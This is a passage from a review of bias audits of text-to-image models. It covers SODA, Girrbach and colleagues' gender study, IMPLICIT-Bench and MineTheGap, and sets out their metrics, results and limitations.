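GPT-4o then labelled every image. It described colours in its own words, such as "navy blue", and chose the other values, such as "sedan", "SUV" and "hatchback", from lists. One of the researchers checked 270 images from the 2025 version and agreed with 95.4% of the labels. In the revision, the researchers repeated part of the audit with two other labelling models, and the scores from each pair of models correlated at 0.85 or higher.

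**Comparing the two sets.** The main score uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of each colour among the plain cars, q₁ to qₖ the shares among the cars for women, and mᵢ the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, then

divergence = ½ × sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ × sum of qᵢ × log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if both sets have the same mix of colours and reaches its maximum if they have no colour in common. Choi and colleagues probably reported the square root of the divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, because two of the published scores are 0.833, the maximum on that scale. On the same scale, 20 silver cars would score 0.46 when compared with ten silver and ten pink cars, and 0.83 when compared with 20 pink ones.

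The score for a group is the average over all eight attributes. If a car changed from always silver to always pink and nothing else changed, the score would be only 0.10, so a striking change in one attribute can have little effect on the score.

Chance also raises the score, because two sets of 20 images rarely have exactly the same mix. To check for this, Choi and colleagues pooled the neutral and cued images, split them at random into two new sets of 20, and repeated the split 1,000 times. GPT Image-1's backpacks for young adults scored 0.175, but 23% of the random splits scored at least that high.

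A second score compares the groups with one another instead of with the neutral images. A third measures how uniform the images are, using the same formula as severity.

### Sippy cups, chocolate-brown bears and rose-gold laptops

The table gives some of the clearest changes. Each percentage is the share of the 20 images that showed the value.

| Product and group | Model | Neutral prompt | With the group named | Version |
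|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, elderly | GPT Image-1 | Cylindrical, 95% | Sippy cup, 100% | 2025 |
| Laptop, elderly | GPT Image-1 | Metal, 100% | Plastic, 90% | 2025 |
| Car, young adults | GPT Image-1 | Sedan, 100% | Hatchback, 100% | 2025 |
| Car, Black people | GPT Image-1 | Sedan, 100% | SUV, 100% | 2025 |
| Teddy bear, Black people | GPT Image-1 | Tan, 85% | Chocolate brown, 100% | 2025 |
| Teddy bear, White people | Imagen 4 | Tan, 100% | Ivory, 75% | 2025 |
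| Cup, men | Imagen 4 | White, 95% | Black, 95% | 2025 |
| Backpack, middle-aged | Imagen 4 | Olive green, 100% | Forest green, 85% | 2025 |
| Laptop, women | Imagen 4 | Silver, 80% | Rose gold, 80% | 2026 |
| Toaster, women | GPT Image-1 | Silver, 100% | Light pink, 90% | 2026 |
| Clock, men | FLUX.2 Pro | Wall clock, 75% | Wristwatch, 100% | 2026 |

GPT Image-1 drew only sedans when the prompt mentioned no one. Its cars were already uniform, and naming a group replaced one default with another. A headline figure in the revision is that all 20 images had the same value for an attribute in 852 cases, or 26.6%. That percentage implies 3,200 cases, which is the number of combinations of five models, eight products, ten prompts and eight attributes. The count therefore appears to include neutral prompts and attributes such as background colour, so it is not a count of stereotypes.

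Some of the changes could be useful. In the revision, GPT Image-1 gave laptops for elderly people larger keys, which might help a user with poor eyesight. But few older people need a sippy cup, and giving one to all of them treats them like infants.

Other changes may come from the wording of the prompts, because "White" and "Black" are also names of colours. In the revision, Qwen Image drew only white cars for White people and only black backpacks for Black people. The model may have applied the colour word to the object instead of linking each group to a preference for that colour. Prompts that described the same groups without colour words would help to separate the two explanations.

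The score also doesn't account for how similar two colours are. Olive green and forest green count as different values, so a change between them, which a shopper might not notice, can score as high as a change from white to black.

Choi and colleagues also looked through all 8,000 images in the revision and found changes that the labels described poorly. For instance, according to the labels, Imagen 4's cups for women had mostly lost their handles and changed from ceramic to plastic. In fact, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro had generated menstrual cups. The researchers call this the most extreme bias in the study, but a menstrual cup is also a reasonable reading of "cup for women".

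GPT Image-1 sometimes wrote "Black is Beautiful" on cups and "Latinx Time" on clocks. Qwen Image printed faces of the named group on laptops, toasters and backpacks, even though the prompt specified no people.

### How much the models differ

| Model | Average score, 2025 | Average score, 2026 | Comparisons significant at the 1% level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | 0.302 | 0.315 | 70 of 72 |
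| FLUX.2 Pro | – | 0.273 | 67 of 72 |
| Qwen Image | – | 0.241 | 62 of 72 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.350 | 0.306 | 52 of 72 |
| SDXL | 0.210 | 0.216 | 18 of 72 |

Each model has 72 comparisons in the revision, one for each pairing of eight products and nine groups. If naming a group had no effect, fewer than one of the 72 would be significant at this level on average.

The last column is more informative than the averages. SDXL scores only slightly below Qwen Image, but far fewer of its comparisons are significant, so much of its score probably reflects chance. SDXL is also the worst at following the prompt. It drew people or more than one product in 56.4% of its images, compared with 22.2% for Imagen 4 and almost none for the other three models. SDXL may therefore appear fair only because it often ignored the prompt, including the words "for women".

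Imagen 4's results changed a lot between the two versions. Its cars for young adults scored 0.626 in 2025, the highest score in the audit, and 0.293 in 2026. GPT-4o had chosen partly different attributes for the second version, and Google may have updated the model in the meantime. With 20 images per prompt and an attribute list that can change, a score for one product and one group is a weak basis for ranking models.

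### Which group the plain product resembles

A low score for a group means that naming the group changes the product little, but also that the plain product already resembles the one the model draws for that group. On average, the plain products were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.235 in 2025 and 0.222 in 2026), followed by those for White people (0.261 and 0.234). They were furthest from those for elderly people in both versions.

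Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral prompts implicitly default to middle-aged and White people. The evidence for age is fairly consistent. In the revision, products for middle-aged people were the closest of the three age groups for every model, although in SDXL they were almost tied with those for young adults. The result for ethnicity depends more on the model:

| Average distance from the plain product, 2026 | White | Asian | Black | Latinx |
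|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | 0.186 | 0.271 | 0.301 | 0.259 |
| GPT Image-1 | 0.253 | 0.302 | 0.325 | 0.317 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.279 | 0.320 | 0.322 | 0.326 |
| SDXL | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| Qwen Image | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.247 | 0.304 |

FLUX.2 Pro shows the pattern most clearly. For Qwen Image, the products for Asian people were slightly closer to the plain ones than the products for White people were. Its plain cars and its cars for Asian people were nearly all silver, while its cars for White people were white.

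Even a consistent pattern would not show that a model's default buyer is middle-aged. Manufacturers rarely advertise a backpack as made for the middle-aged, so the phrase may simply add little to the image, which would also produce a low score. A control prompt such as "a backpack for people" would show how much the image changes when the prompt mentions a user without naming a group, but the audit does not include one.

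### Asking the model to avoid stereotypes

In the revision, Choi and colleagues also tested whether a user could remove the differences by adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt. They ran this test on images of cars and sofas from three models, comparing the pairs of groups that had differed most.

| Model | Change in difference between groups | Change in uniformity within groups |
|---|---|---|
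| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

Differences between groups shrank in all three models, but only FLUX.2 Pro's images also became more varied within each group. GPT Image-1's cars for men and women had looked quite different and became nearly identical. An audit that measured only differences between groups would count this as a success, even though the model had replaced two stereotyped cars with a single standard one.

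The changes in uniformity differed between models and were not statistically significant overall. The researchers also chose the most extreme cases for this test, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again, so part of the reduction may not be due to the added words.

Even without a request to avoid stereotypes, changing "for" to "designed for" reduced the difference between groups by 10.6%, while changing it to "targeted at" left the difference almost unchanged.

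Several of the models in the audit have since been retired, but the rose-gold laptop stereotype persists. When Choi and colleagues ran the same prompts on Google's newer Nano Banana 2, all 20 laptops for women were rose gold.

### Men and women in 2.3 million everyday scenes

Girrbach and colleagues reversed the procedure by leaving gender out of the prompt and measuring it in the image. They had five models each generate 200 images for each of 3,217 prompts.

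Software detected the people in each image and labelled their perceived gender. The researchers discarded images with no people or with both men and women, which left 2,293,295 images, or 71%. They then calculated the share of women for each prompt and grouped prompts with similar meanings.

After filtering, each model had on average about 143 images per prompt, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Results for groups of prompts are more precise because they combine many more images.

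The table converts the shares already given for four activities to severity scores.

| Activity | Share of women | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% | 0.47 |
| Baking | 76% | 0.20 |
| Maintaining cars | 8% | 0.60 |
| Mowing lawns | 3% | 0.81 |

The male default for mowing lawns was stronger than the female default for baby care. Women were underrepresented in activities related to finance and appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with other people, while men appeared mostly in scenes of technical or physical work. This division between care and technical work appears in jobs as well as household tasks, which is consistent with the absence of male nurses from the images that Vandewiele and colleagues generated with six models.

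An auditor can compare images of an occupation with labour statistics, but those statistics do not record who bakes or mows the lawn at home. Time-use surveys would be a closer reference distribution. Without such a comparison, the figures show that the models depict a traditional division of housework, but not whether they exaggerate the real one.

A model's general tendency to draw men or women also affects the comparison. In Balestri's audit, Gemini drew women in 94% of its images of an unspecified person. If Gemini drew women in 88% of baby-care images, that would be slightly below its usual share, so baby care would not explain why they were women. In Girrbach and colleagues' results, the share of women ranges from 3% to 88% depending on the activity, which no single default could produce.

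Discarding images that show both men and women can distort an audit's result. Suppose a model draws 200 pictures of a family kitchen, of which 60 show only women, 20 show only men and 120 show both. The audit would count only the 80 single-gender pictures and report 75% women. But 180 of the 200 pictures include a woman and 140 include a man, a much smaller imbalance. This is most likely to matter for scenes that people often share, such as restaurants and living rooms, and matters less for tasks that the model usually shows one person doing.

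The gender label doesn't record age or race, so the 88% figure would be the same whether the women caring for babies were all young and white or varied widely in age and race. The label also depends on visible signs such as hair and clothing. If a helmet hides a worker's face, the software might treat the helmet itself as a sign that the worker is a man, which would make the link between men and physical work look stronger.

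### Associations run in two directions

SODA measures how often a laptop is rose gold when the prompt says it is for women. Girrbach and colleagues measure how often a person is a woman when the prompt describes baby care. Neither measures the association in the other direction. A model that draws women in 88% of baby-care scenes might hardly ever draw a baby when the prompt is "a woman". Similarly, a model that makes every laptop for women rose gold might draw men as often as women when the prompt is "a person with a rose-gold laptop".

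The two audits also support different claims about defaults. A user who types "laptop for women" has asked for something suited to women, and SODA shows how stereotyped the model's interpretation of that request is. It does not show what a woman gets when she asks for "a laptop", which is a default without a demographic cue, like those in *GRADE*. The results from Girrbach and colleagues do concern unprompted defaults, because the user never mentioned gender.

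*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023), an earlier link between the two approaches, compares images from three Stable Diffusion models using sets of three prompts that differ only in the word for the person's gender. Changing that word also changed parts of the picture that did not show the person. The models are now old, but the result shows why labeling gender alone is not enough, even when the prompt is about people.

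An auditor could combine the two designs by generating images of "a person using a laptop" and labelling the person's gender and the laptop's colour, neither of which the prompt specifies. Counting the combinations would show what share of the women have rose-gold laptops and what share of the rose-gold laptops belong to women.

Both audits are also limited by their use of English prompts. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2025) compares prompts in several languages, allowing for differences in how their grammar marks gender, and finds that the strength of gender bias varies by language. The share of women among people baking, for example, might therefore differ if a user described the same kitchen in another language.

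## IMPLICIT-Bench: whether an explicit request overrides a stereotyped default

A user can name an attribute that differs from a model's default, but the model may still draw the default. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled image for "a woman mover". In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing requests that match a stereotype with requests that contradict it.

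### Earlier evidence from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) gave some of the first examples of explicit requests failing to override a stereotype. Stable Diffusion mostly generated people with darker skin for "a white poor person", and added features such as blue eyes. When prompted with "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL·E generated a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else, although it correctly showed "a blonde woman leading a meeting". The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples do not show how often such requests fail.

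*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran et al., 2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 more systematically, across 135 nationalities. It compared images for a plain prompt, such as "a Bangladeshi person", with images for prompts that added a known stereotype ("poor") or a different attribute ("rich"). As measured by CLIP, the plain images were more similar to the stereotyped ones for 121 nationalities. This is good evidence that the model's defaults are stereotyped, but weaker evidence about whether the model follows explicit requests, because the similarity scores don't measure how many of the images for "a rich Bangladeshi person" depicted someone rich.

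### From recorded stereotypes to prompt triplets

*IMPLICIT-Bench* uses triplets, which are sets of three prompts for the same scene:

- **Neutral:** "A mover helping with relocation."
- **Stereotype:** "A man mover helping with relocation."
- **Opposite:** "A woman mover helping with relocation."

Each triplet comes from a unit, which has a subject (the mover), a stereotypical attribute (man), an opposite attribute (woman) and the relation between them (gender). The neutral prompt shows the model's default, and the other two show whether the model follows a request for either attribute.

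The stereotypes come from two English datasets for testing language models. For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021), US crowdworkers received a term, such as a profession or a nationality, and wrote one stereotypical association, one that contradicted the stereotype and one that made no sense. For *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), US crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they describe, such as "Jerome was very fast and athletic" and the same sentence about Tom.

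The language model GPT-5.4-mini turned these sentences into 4,705 candidate units and wrote the prompts. It interpreted Jerome as Black and Tom as White, and produced a triplet about a person sprinting on a track.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) found flaws in both source datasets, such as identifying groups only by first names. In one *StereoSet* example, the stereotypical mover is "huge and gruff", while the other is a woman who carefully moves the customer's belongings, so gender, build and manner all change at once. In samples of 100 pairs, at most 6% had none of the problems on the researchers' list.

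Reducing each pair to a single contrast removes some of this confusion. Dai and colleagues also asked 12 student volunteers from their research group to check 100 of the final units. The volunteers recognised the association as a real stereotype in 75.9% of their answers, rejected it in 7.3% and were unsure in the rest.

Profession stereotypes are the largest group, with 698 of the 1,831 units in the final benchmark. Some concern gender, like the mover, but others concern personal traits. One triplet contrasts a smart chess player with a dumb one, and another unit an intimidating army commander with a kind and compassionate one. Nadeem and colleagues found that "nerdy", "pushy" and "greedy" were among the most characteristic words in their profession examples. An audit that counts men and women in each job, like the one by Girrbach and colleagues, cannot detect associations with personal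 traits.

### How the benchmark selects its scenes

Many recorded stereotypes do not appear in a model's images, so the researchers kept only those that Qwen-Image already tended to show. Qwen-Image generated three images for each prompt, using three seeds. Two VQA models then scored every image from 0 (no sign of the stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical). For each seed, the researchers calculated

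lean = |neutral score − opposite score| − |neutral score − stereotype score|

If the image of "a mover" scored 4, the image of "a man mover" 5 and the image of "a woman mover" 1, the lean would be |4 − 1| − |4 − 5| = 2. A positive lean means the neutral image is closer to the stereotype. The researchers kept a unit if either VQA model gave it a positive average lean over the three seeds, which left 1,831 of the 4,705 candidates.

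The benchmark's scenes were chosen because Qwen-Image had a stereotyped default for them, so the results do not show how often a typical prompt produces a stereotype.

Some units may also have passed by chance, because three images are a small sample. To check, Dai and colleagues generated images with new seeds for 300 of the kept units and 300 of the rejected ones. As measured with one of the two VQA models, 61.2% of the kept units still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. With the original seeds and the same VQA model, the figure for those kept units was 86.6%. Most of the selected defaults are real, but the main results use the original images and so probably overstate the defaults somewhat.

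Selection also removed stereotypes that other models show. Stable Diffusion 3 leaned towards the stereotype in 17.5% of the rejected units (about 500). A developer who tested only the benchmark's scenes would miss these cases.

Many of the neutral prompts are not neutral either. GPT-5.6 examined the neutral prompts for 300 candidate units and judged only 37% of them free of any hint of either attribute. For example, the neutral prompt for a contrast between rich and poor is "A person at a grocery counter counting a few bills", which suggests someone short of money. A model that draws a poor person there may just be responding to the scene. Nadeem and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked crowdworkers for neutral associations. They dropped these associations because other workers often classified them as stereotypes or their opposites.

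Detailed scenes still have an advantage over templates such as "a photo of a mover". In images from Stable Diffusion 3, a VQA model recognised one of the two attributes in 33.3% of the scene images and 24.5% of the template images. The more common attribute for the same subject could also change with the scene, so an audit that uses only templates can miss defaults that appear in more specific scenes.

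### How often Qwen-Image follows each request

To measure defaults and requests, the researchers used a simpler test than the 0–5 score. They gave a VQA model, Qwen3-VL, the image and the two attributes in random order, without indicating which attribute was the stereotype. The model chose the attribute that better matched the image, or "neither".

With neutral prompts, 52.5% of Qwen-Image's images showed the stereotype, 5.4% showed the opposite and the rest showed neither. A second labeller, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often and found the stereotype in 37.0% of images and the opposite in 3.5%. The rates depend on the labeller, but both labellers found the stereotype about ten times as often as the opposite. One chose the stereotype and the other chose the opposite for only 0.8% of the images.

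Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of explicit requests for the stereotyped attribute and 48.1% of explicit requests for the opposite, as judged by Qwen3-VL. The table groups the triplets by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype.

| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Triplets | Stereotype requests followed | Opposite requests followed | Opposite requests that produced the stereotype |
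|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Qwen-Image had drawn the stereotype in all of these scenes without being asked, so the 97.3% is weak evidence of instruction following. As the default gets stronger, the gap between stereotype and opposite requests widens because stereotype requests succeed more often. The success rate for opposite requests does not fall. It is lowest where there was no default, probably because that group contains many attributes that are hard to draw or recognise.

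The last column is better evidence that defaults resist requests. In the group with the strongest defaults, asking for the opposite of the stereotype usually worked, but 31% of images still showed the stereotype, down from 100%.

This result also held in further tests. With fresh seeds, 32.3% of the opposite requests in the strongest group produced the stereotype. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used in the selection, produced the stereotype for 47.6% of opposite requests in the scenes where its own default was strongest. In those scenes, it followed 96.4% of stereotype requests but 37.8% of opposite ones.

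It is less clear why the opposite requests fail. The model may be repeating a strong association from its training data, but some opposite attributes may also be harder to draw. A chess player studying the board looks thoughtful, and it is not obvious how to draw "a dumb chess player". Difficulty cannot explain the mover example, since Qwen-Image can easily draw women. Separate results for contrasts that are equally easy to draw in both directions would help distinguish the two explanations. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation between strong defaults and failed requests but have not shown that one causes the other.

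The results also suggest a problem with overall scores for following prompts. For example, Luo and colleagues reported one explicit score per model, which combined requests that fit a stereotype with requests that contradicted it. If a model followed 97% of the requests that fit a stereotype and 54% of those that contradicted it, and the two were equally common, its score would be about 75%. That score would not show that nearly all the failures affected users who wanted something unstereotypical.

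### Attributes an image cannot reliably show

One triplet in the benchmark includes a prompt for a person with autism at a birthday party and another for a person without autism. An ordinary photograph would not show the difference, so a VQA model's answer of "neither" for these images does not establish that the image model is free of stereotypes about autism.

Dai and colleagues looked for such attributes with two checks. If an image model can draw both attributes and the labeller can recognise them, both explicit requests should often succeed with the same seed. The labeller should also identify one of the attributes in many of the neutral images. Four types of stereotype failed both checks with both labellers. The table shows these four types, with gender for comparison, and gives results from Qwen3-VL first and GPT-5.4 second.

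| Type of stereotype | Units | Neutral images labelled "neither" | Both requests succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 370 | 27% / 44% | 53% / 44% |
| Disability | 18 | 87% / 96% | 6% / 4% |
| Nationality | 35 | 86% / 93% | 7% / 4% |
| Sexual orientation | 25 | 91% / 95% | 8% / 5% |
| Socioeconomic status | 73 | 72% / 83% | 12% / 5% |

A low rate of stereotypes in the last four rows is therefore not evidence of fairness. The researchers keep these 151 units in the benchmark but recommend reporting them separately. Removing them barely changes the main result. In the group with the strongest defaults, Qwen-Image still followed 97.3% of requests for the stereotype and 54.2% of requests for the opposite.

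Better labellers would not fully solve the problem. A model could make "a gay man painting on a canvas" look different from "a straight man painting on a canvas" only by adding a visible sign of sexual orientation. That sign might itself be a stereotype, so a model could score better on the audit by stereotyping people more clearly. Disability is more varied, since a picture can show a wheelchair but usually not autism, so an average for the whole category is hard to interpret.

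Jha and colleagues dealt with this problem before generating any images. Three annotators judged whether a picture could show each of 1,994 attributes from a collection of stereotypes about nationalities, and all three agreed that it could for only 385. These included "poor", which they thought viewers could infer from visual cues. The high rate of "neither" for socioeconomic status in *IMPLICIT-Bench* suggests that even when a picture could show an attribute, the attribute can be hard to identify in the images a model produces.

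### Scores for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2

Dai and colleagues also ran the neutral prompts on two recent commercial models and on Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives the average stereotype score, on the 0–5 scale, from two VQA models. Qwen3-VL scored all the images, while InternVL3, which had no role in building the benchmark, scored images for 297 of the triplets.

| Model | Score from Qwen3-VL | Score from InternVL3 | Requests that returned no image |
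|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 1.68 | 0.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 1.65 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 1.36 | 0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 1.53 | 21.2% |

GPT Image 2 scored highest with both labellers, even though the researchers had chosen the scenes using a different model's defaults. It also depicted the prompt correctly in 99.6% of its images, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. Evidently, a model can follow prompts well and still use stereotypes for details the prompt leaves out. When the prompt described a bride and groom at an outdoor wedding without mentioning race, all four models drew a white couple.

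InternVL3's scores are about half as high, so the claim that all four models average above 3 depends on the labeller. The 12 volunteers' ratings support the higher figures. They averaged 3.17 for the neutral images the volunteers saw, and for individual images they were much closer to Qwen3-VL's ratings than to InternVL3's.

Nano Banana 2's score is hard to compare with the others because it covers only the prompts the model accepted, and the model refused many, including 44.0% of those in the race category. One refused prompt, "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order", mentions no demographic group.

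The commercial models received only the neutral prompts, so their scores show that the models have stereotyped defaults in these scenes, but not whether they would draw a woman mover on request.

### Reducing a default requires knowing what it is

Using the neutral prompts, Dai and colleagues tested two ways a developer could try to correct Qwen-Image's defaults before the user notices them. Neither method retrains the model.

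Prompt rewriting uses a language model to make the prompt less likely to produce a stereotype. Given no further information, the language model changed the mover prompt to "A professional mover assisting with a relocation, dressed in work attire...", which does not address gender. When the researchers supplied the unit for that prompt, it wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

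**Embedding steering** changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the image model. One version subtracts the representation of "A man mover helping with relocation" from that of "A woman mover helping with relocation", then adds twice the difference to the representation of the neutral prompt.

Either method could lower the stereotype score by producing an unrelated picture. The researchers therefore gave each image zero points if it no longer matched the neutral prompt, and otherwise 100 × (1 − stereotype score / 5) points. A matching image with a stereotype score of 3 would earn 40 points. Unmodified Qwen-Image averaged 27.4 points.

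IMPLICIT-Bench compared the methods after giving them different amounts of information about the stereotype. In the retrieval tests, software searched the benchmark's units for the one whose text was most similar to the prompt. The table shows the change in points.

| Information about the stereotype | Prompt rewriting | Best version of steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not applicable |
| Retrieved, with the correct unit removed from the list | −1.2 | −1.7 |
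| Retrieved from the full list | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| The correct unit | +8.6 | +9.5 |

The software retrieved the correct unit for only 40% of the prompts, which explains most of the difference between the last two rows. When the correct unit was not on the list, a similar one did not help. For the army commander, whose stereotype was "intimidating", the software retrieved a unit about a similar subject whose stereotype was being smartly dressed.

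Steering with the correct unit lowered the average stereotype score from 3.39 to 1.99, but it also lowered the share of images that matched the prompt from 87.5% to 67.5%. Another version of steering lowered the stereotype score to 1.01, but only 23.2% of its images matched the prompt. Rewriting with the correct unit reduced the share of matching images less, to 80.4%.

The gains also depend on which model labels the images. Qwen3-VL both wrote the new prompts and scored the images, so the researchers had InternVL3 rescore part of the results for the correct units. InternVL3 also found fewer stereotypes, but none of the methods it rescored significantly improved the combined score. The evidence that these methods can reduce a known stereotype is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the images overall.

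### Stereotypes that nobody has recorded

Unanticipated associations are harder to fix because a user has to notice a default before asking for something else and, as Zeng and colleagues pointed out, a developer has to know which bias to correct. The general instruction to avoid stereotypes did not improve Qwen-Image's combined score. If a model gave every kind-looking commander grey hair, neither a user's explicit request nor a targeted rewrite would help until someone noticed the pattern.

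*IMPLICIT-Bench* cannot find such patterns, because each triplet starts with a stereotype that a crowdworker had already written. The stereotypes also reflect where those crowdworkers lived. Nangia and colleagues based their nine categories on those that US employment law protects, and they state that their examples cover only bias widely acknowledged in the United States. Nadeem and colleagues limited their workers to one country because stereotypes can differ between countries. A stereotype about a caste, region or profession that is familiar in India or Nigeria but not in the United States is likely to be missing, so a low score on the benchmark would not show that a model avoids it.

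## MineTheGap: searching for prompts with narrow results

In *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, December 2025), a language model writes the prompts, and a search keeps the ones whose images cover the fewest plausible interpretations of the prompt. The audit doesn't start from recorded stereotypes, existing captions or a fixed set of attributes.

### Comparing images with variations of the prompt

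For each prompt, the language model Llama 3.1 writes 15 variations that keep its meaning but add a detail it left open. For "A photo of a doctor", the variations include "A photo of a doctor in a busy emergency room" and "A photo of a female doctor". The image model generates 15 images from the original prompt, and CLIP measures how similar each image is to each variation. The variations serve as the reference distribution, and if no image resembles a variation, the method treats that variation as missing.

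The score combines three numbers:

- **V** measures how well the images cover the variations. For each variation, take its similarity to the closest image, then take a low percentile of these values.
- **I** measures how well the variations cover the images. For each image, take its similarity to the closest variation, then take the same low percentile.
- **M** is the mean of all the similarities.

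score = ½ × (V + I) / M

A lower score means more bias. Dividing by M is necessary because CLIP's similarities tend to be higher for some subjects than for others.

Suppose there are only three images and three variations, and the percentile is simply the minimum. All three images show a female nurse on a ward:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Closest image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse on a ward | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
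| Male nurse on a ward | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Nurse outdoors | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Closest variation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | |

V is 0.20, the lowest value in the last column, and I is 0.29, the lowest in the last row. Their average is 0.245 and M is about 0.237, so the score is about 1.04. "Nurse outdoors" is the worst-matched variation.

If each image matched a different variation, with similarities of 0.30 for the matching pairs and 0.20 for the rest, V and I would both be 0.30. M would be about 0.233 and the score about 1.29.

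With 15 images and 15 variations, Cohen and colleagues use the fourth-smallest value, roughly the 25th percentile. Up to three variations can therefore go unmatched with little effect on the score. Only one of the 15 doctor variations specifies a woman, so a model that drew only men but matched the other 14 variations would score about as well as one that also drew women.

The method also lists the four worst-matched variations, which can reveal a gap that isn't visible in the score. FLUX.1-schnell drew no female doctors, and "A photo of a female doctor" was on its list. Three versions of Stable Diffusion each drew at least one woman, and their lists contained other variations, such as a doctor examining a patient. But the list always has four entries, even if the images match all 15 variations well.

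### A genetic search over prompts

A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects the best candidates and alters them to make new ones. Here, the candidates are prompts of up to eight words:

1. Llama writes 15 varied prompts.
2. The program scores each prompt and selects the five with the lowest scores.
3. Llama writes two mutations of each selected prompt. Unlike a variation, a mutation can change the subject, for example from "A photo of a doctor" to "A dentist in a clinic".
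4. Llama adds five unrelated prompts, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one subject. The 15 new prompts then go back to step 2.

The program records the lowest-scoring prompts from all rounds. A run of 25 rounds scores 375 prompts and 5,625 images. The program consistently reached lower scores than a baseline in which Llama wrote 15 unrelated prompts each round, so selection and mutation improve the search.

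A search that keeps the lowest of hundreds of scores will also keep some prompts whose 15 images were unusually alike by chance. Madras and colleagues, who found many false discoveries in automated searches, tested reserving half the budget for checking each discovery on new output. This brought the share of false discoveries close to the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

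Cohen and colleagues made a partial check by running the prompts found for each model on the other three. The scores stayed fairly low, which chance in the first model's images cannot explain. Each model still scored lowest on its own prompts, which could reflect either its particular defaults or chance in the selected images.

### Dogs on grass and missing settings

In one example, FLUX.1-schnell always drew a playing dog on a grass field. Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up, and in another search, croissants always appeared singly and from a similar angle. "Field", "forest" and "green" were among the most common words in the lowest-scoring prompts. When the researchers prompted the models for the missing variations, the models generally drew them, so they were capable of more variety than they showed by default.

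To summarise the results, Cohen and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 all the prompts and their missing variations. It generated 15 categories, such as food, weather and materials, with a list of words for each. A prompt counted towards a category if any of its four missing variations contained a word from the category's list that was not in the prompt. Categories related to setting were the most frequent for all four models, followed by nature.

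The ranking of categories may partly reflect what Llama tends to write. Six of the 15 doctor variations name a setting, but only two name a gender. If the program picked four of the 15 at random, at least one would name a setting 91% of the time and a gender 48% of the time. Comparing the missing variations with all the variations would show whether settings are missing more often than expected by chance.

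### Tests against labour statistics and human judgement

To test the score, Cohen and colleagues took images of 40 professions that Luccioni and colleagues had generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ranked the professions by score and by the imbalance between men and women in each profession in the US workforce, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

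| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MineTheGap with CLIP | 0.72 |
| "Stable Bias" | 0.68 |
| OpenBias | 0.64 |
| MineTheGap with SigLIP | 0.63 |
| MineTheGap with SigLIP 2 | 0.62 |

The researchers chose CLIP over SigLIP and SigLIP 2 because it did best on this test. With either alternative, their method would have come last. Forty professions are also probably too few to show that 0.72 is really better than 0.64.

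The test does not cover the open-ended part of the method either, because the researchers combined a fixed list of genders and races instead of asking Llama for variations. A model's images also need not match the makeup of the workforce. If a model drew only men for every profession, a perfect measure of its gender bias would not correlate with labour statistics.

The comparison with human judgement tests the method more directly. Each of 40 questions showed a prompt from the search and a random prompt, with 15 images for each. Thirty people answered each question by choosing the set that looked less biased in attributes its prompt left open. A majority chose the set from the search in only four questions.

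The difference in score between the two prompts correlated at 0.71 with the share of people who chose each one. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the percentile that gave the highest correlation in the same study. The correlation was positive at every percentile they tried, so the score captures something that people recognise as bias.

The score also indicated more bias, as expected, when the researchers raised the guidance scale, which usually makes images less varied. They tested this on 45 random prompts and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The ranking of the four main models, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the least biased to FLUX.1-schnell as the most, agrees with *GRADE*.

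### Where OpenBias and MineTheGap differ

In the hot dog example mentioned earlier, the prompt was "The person is holding a hot dog with onions on it". OpenBias generated questions about the person, whom the images did not show, and about the type of food, which the prompt had already specified. The missing variations from *MineTheGap* concerned the location and the presence of a child, which better indicated what the close-ups left out.

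The prompt "A person wears purple and black striped socks" caused a similar problem. OpenBias asked only about the colour of the socks. MineTheGap's variations placed the wearer in front of a building or on a mountain trail, which highlighted that the images showed only the socks.

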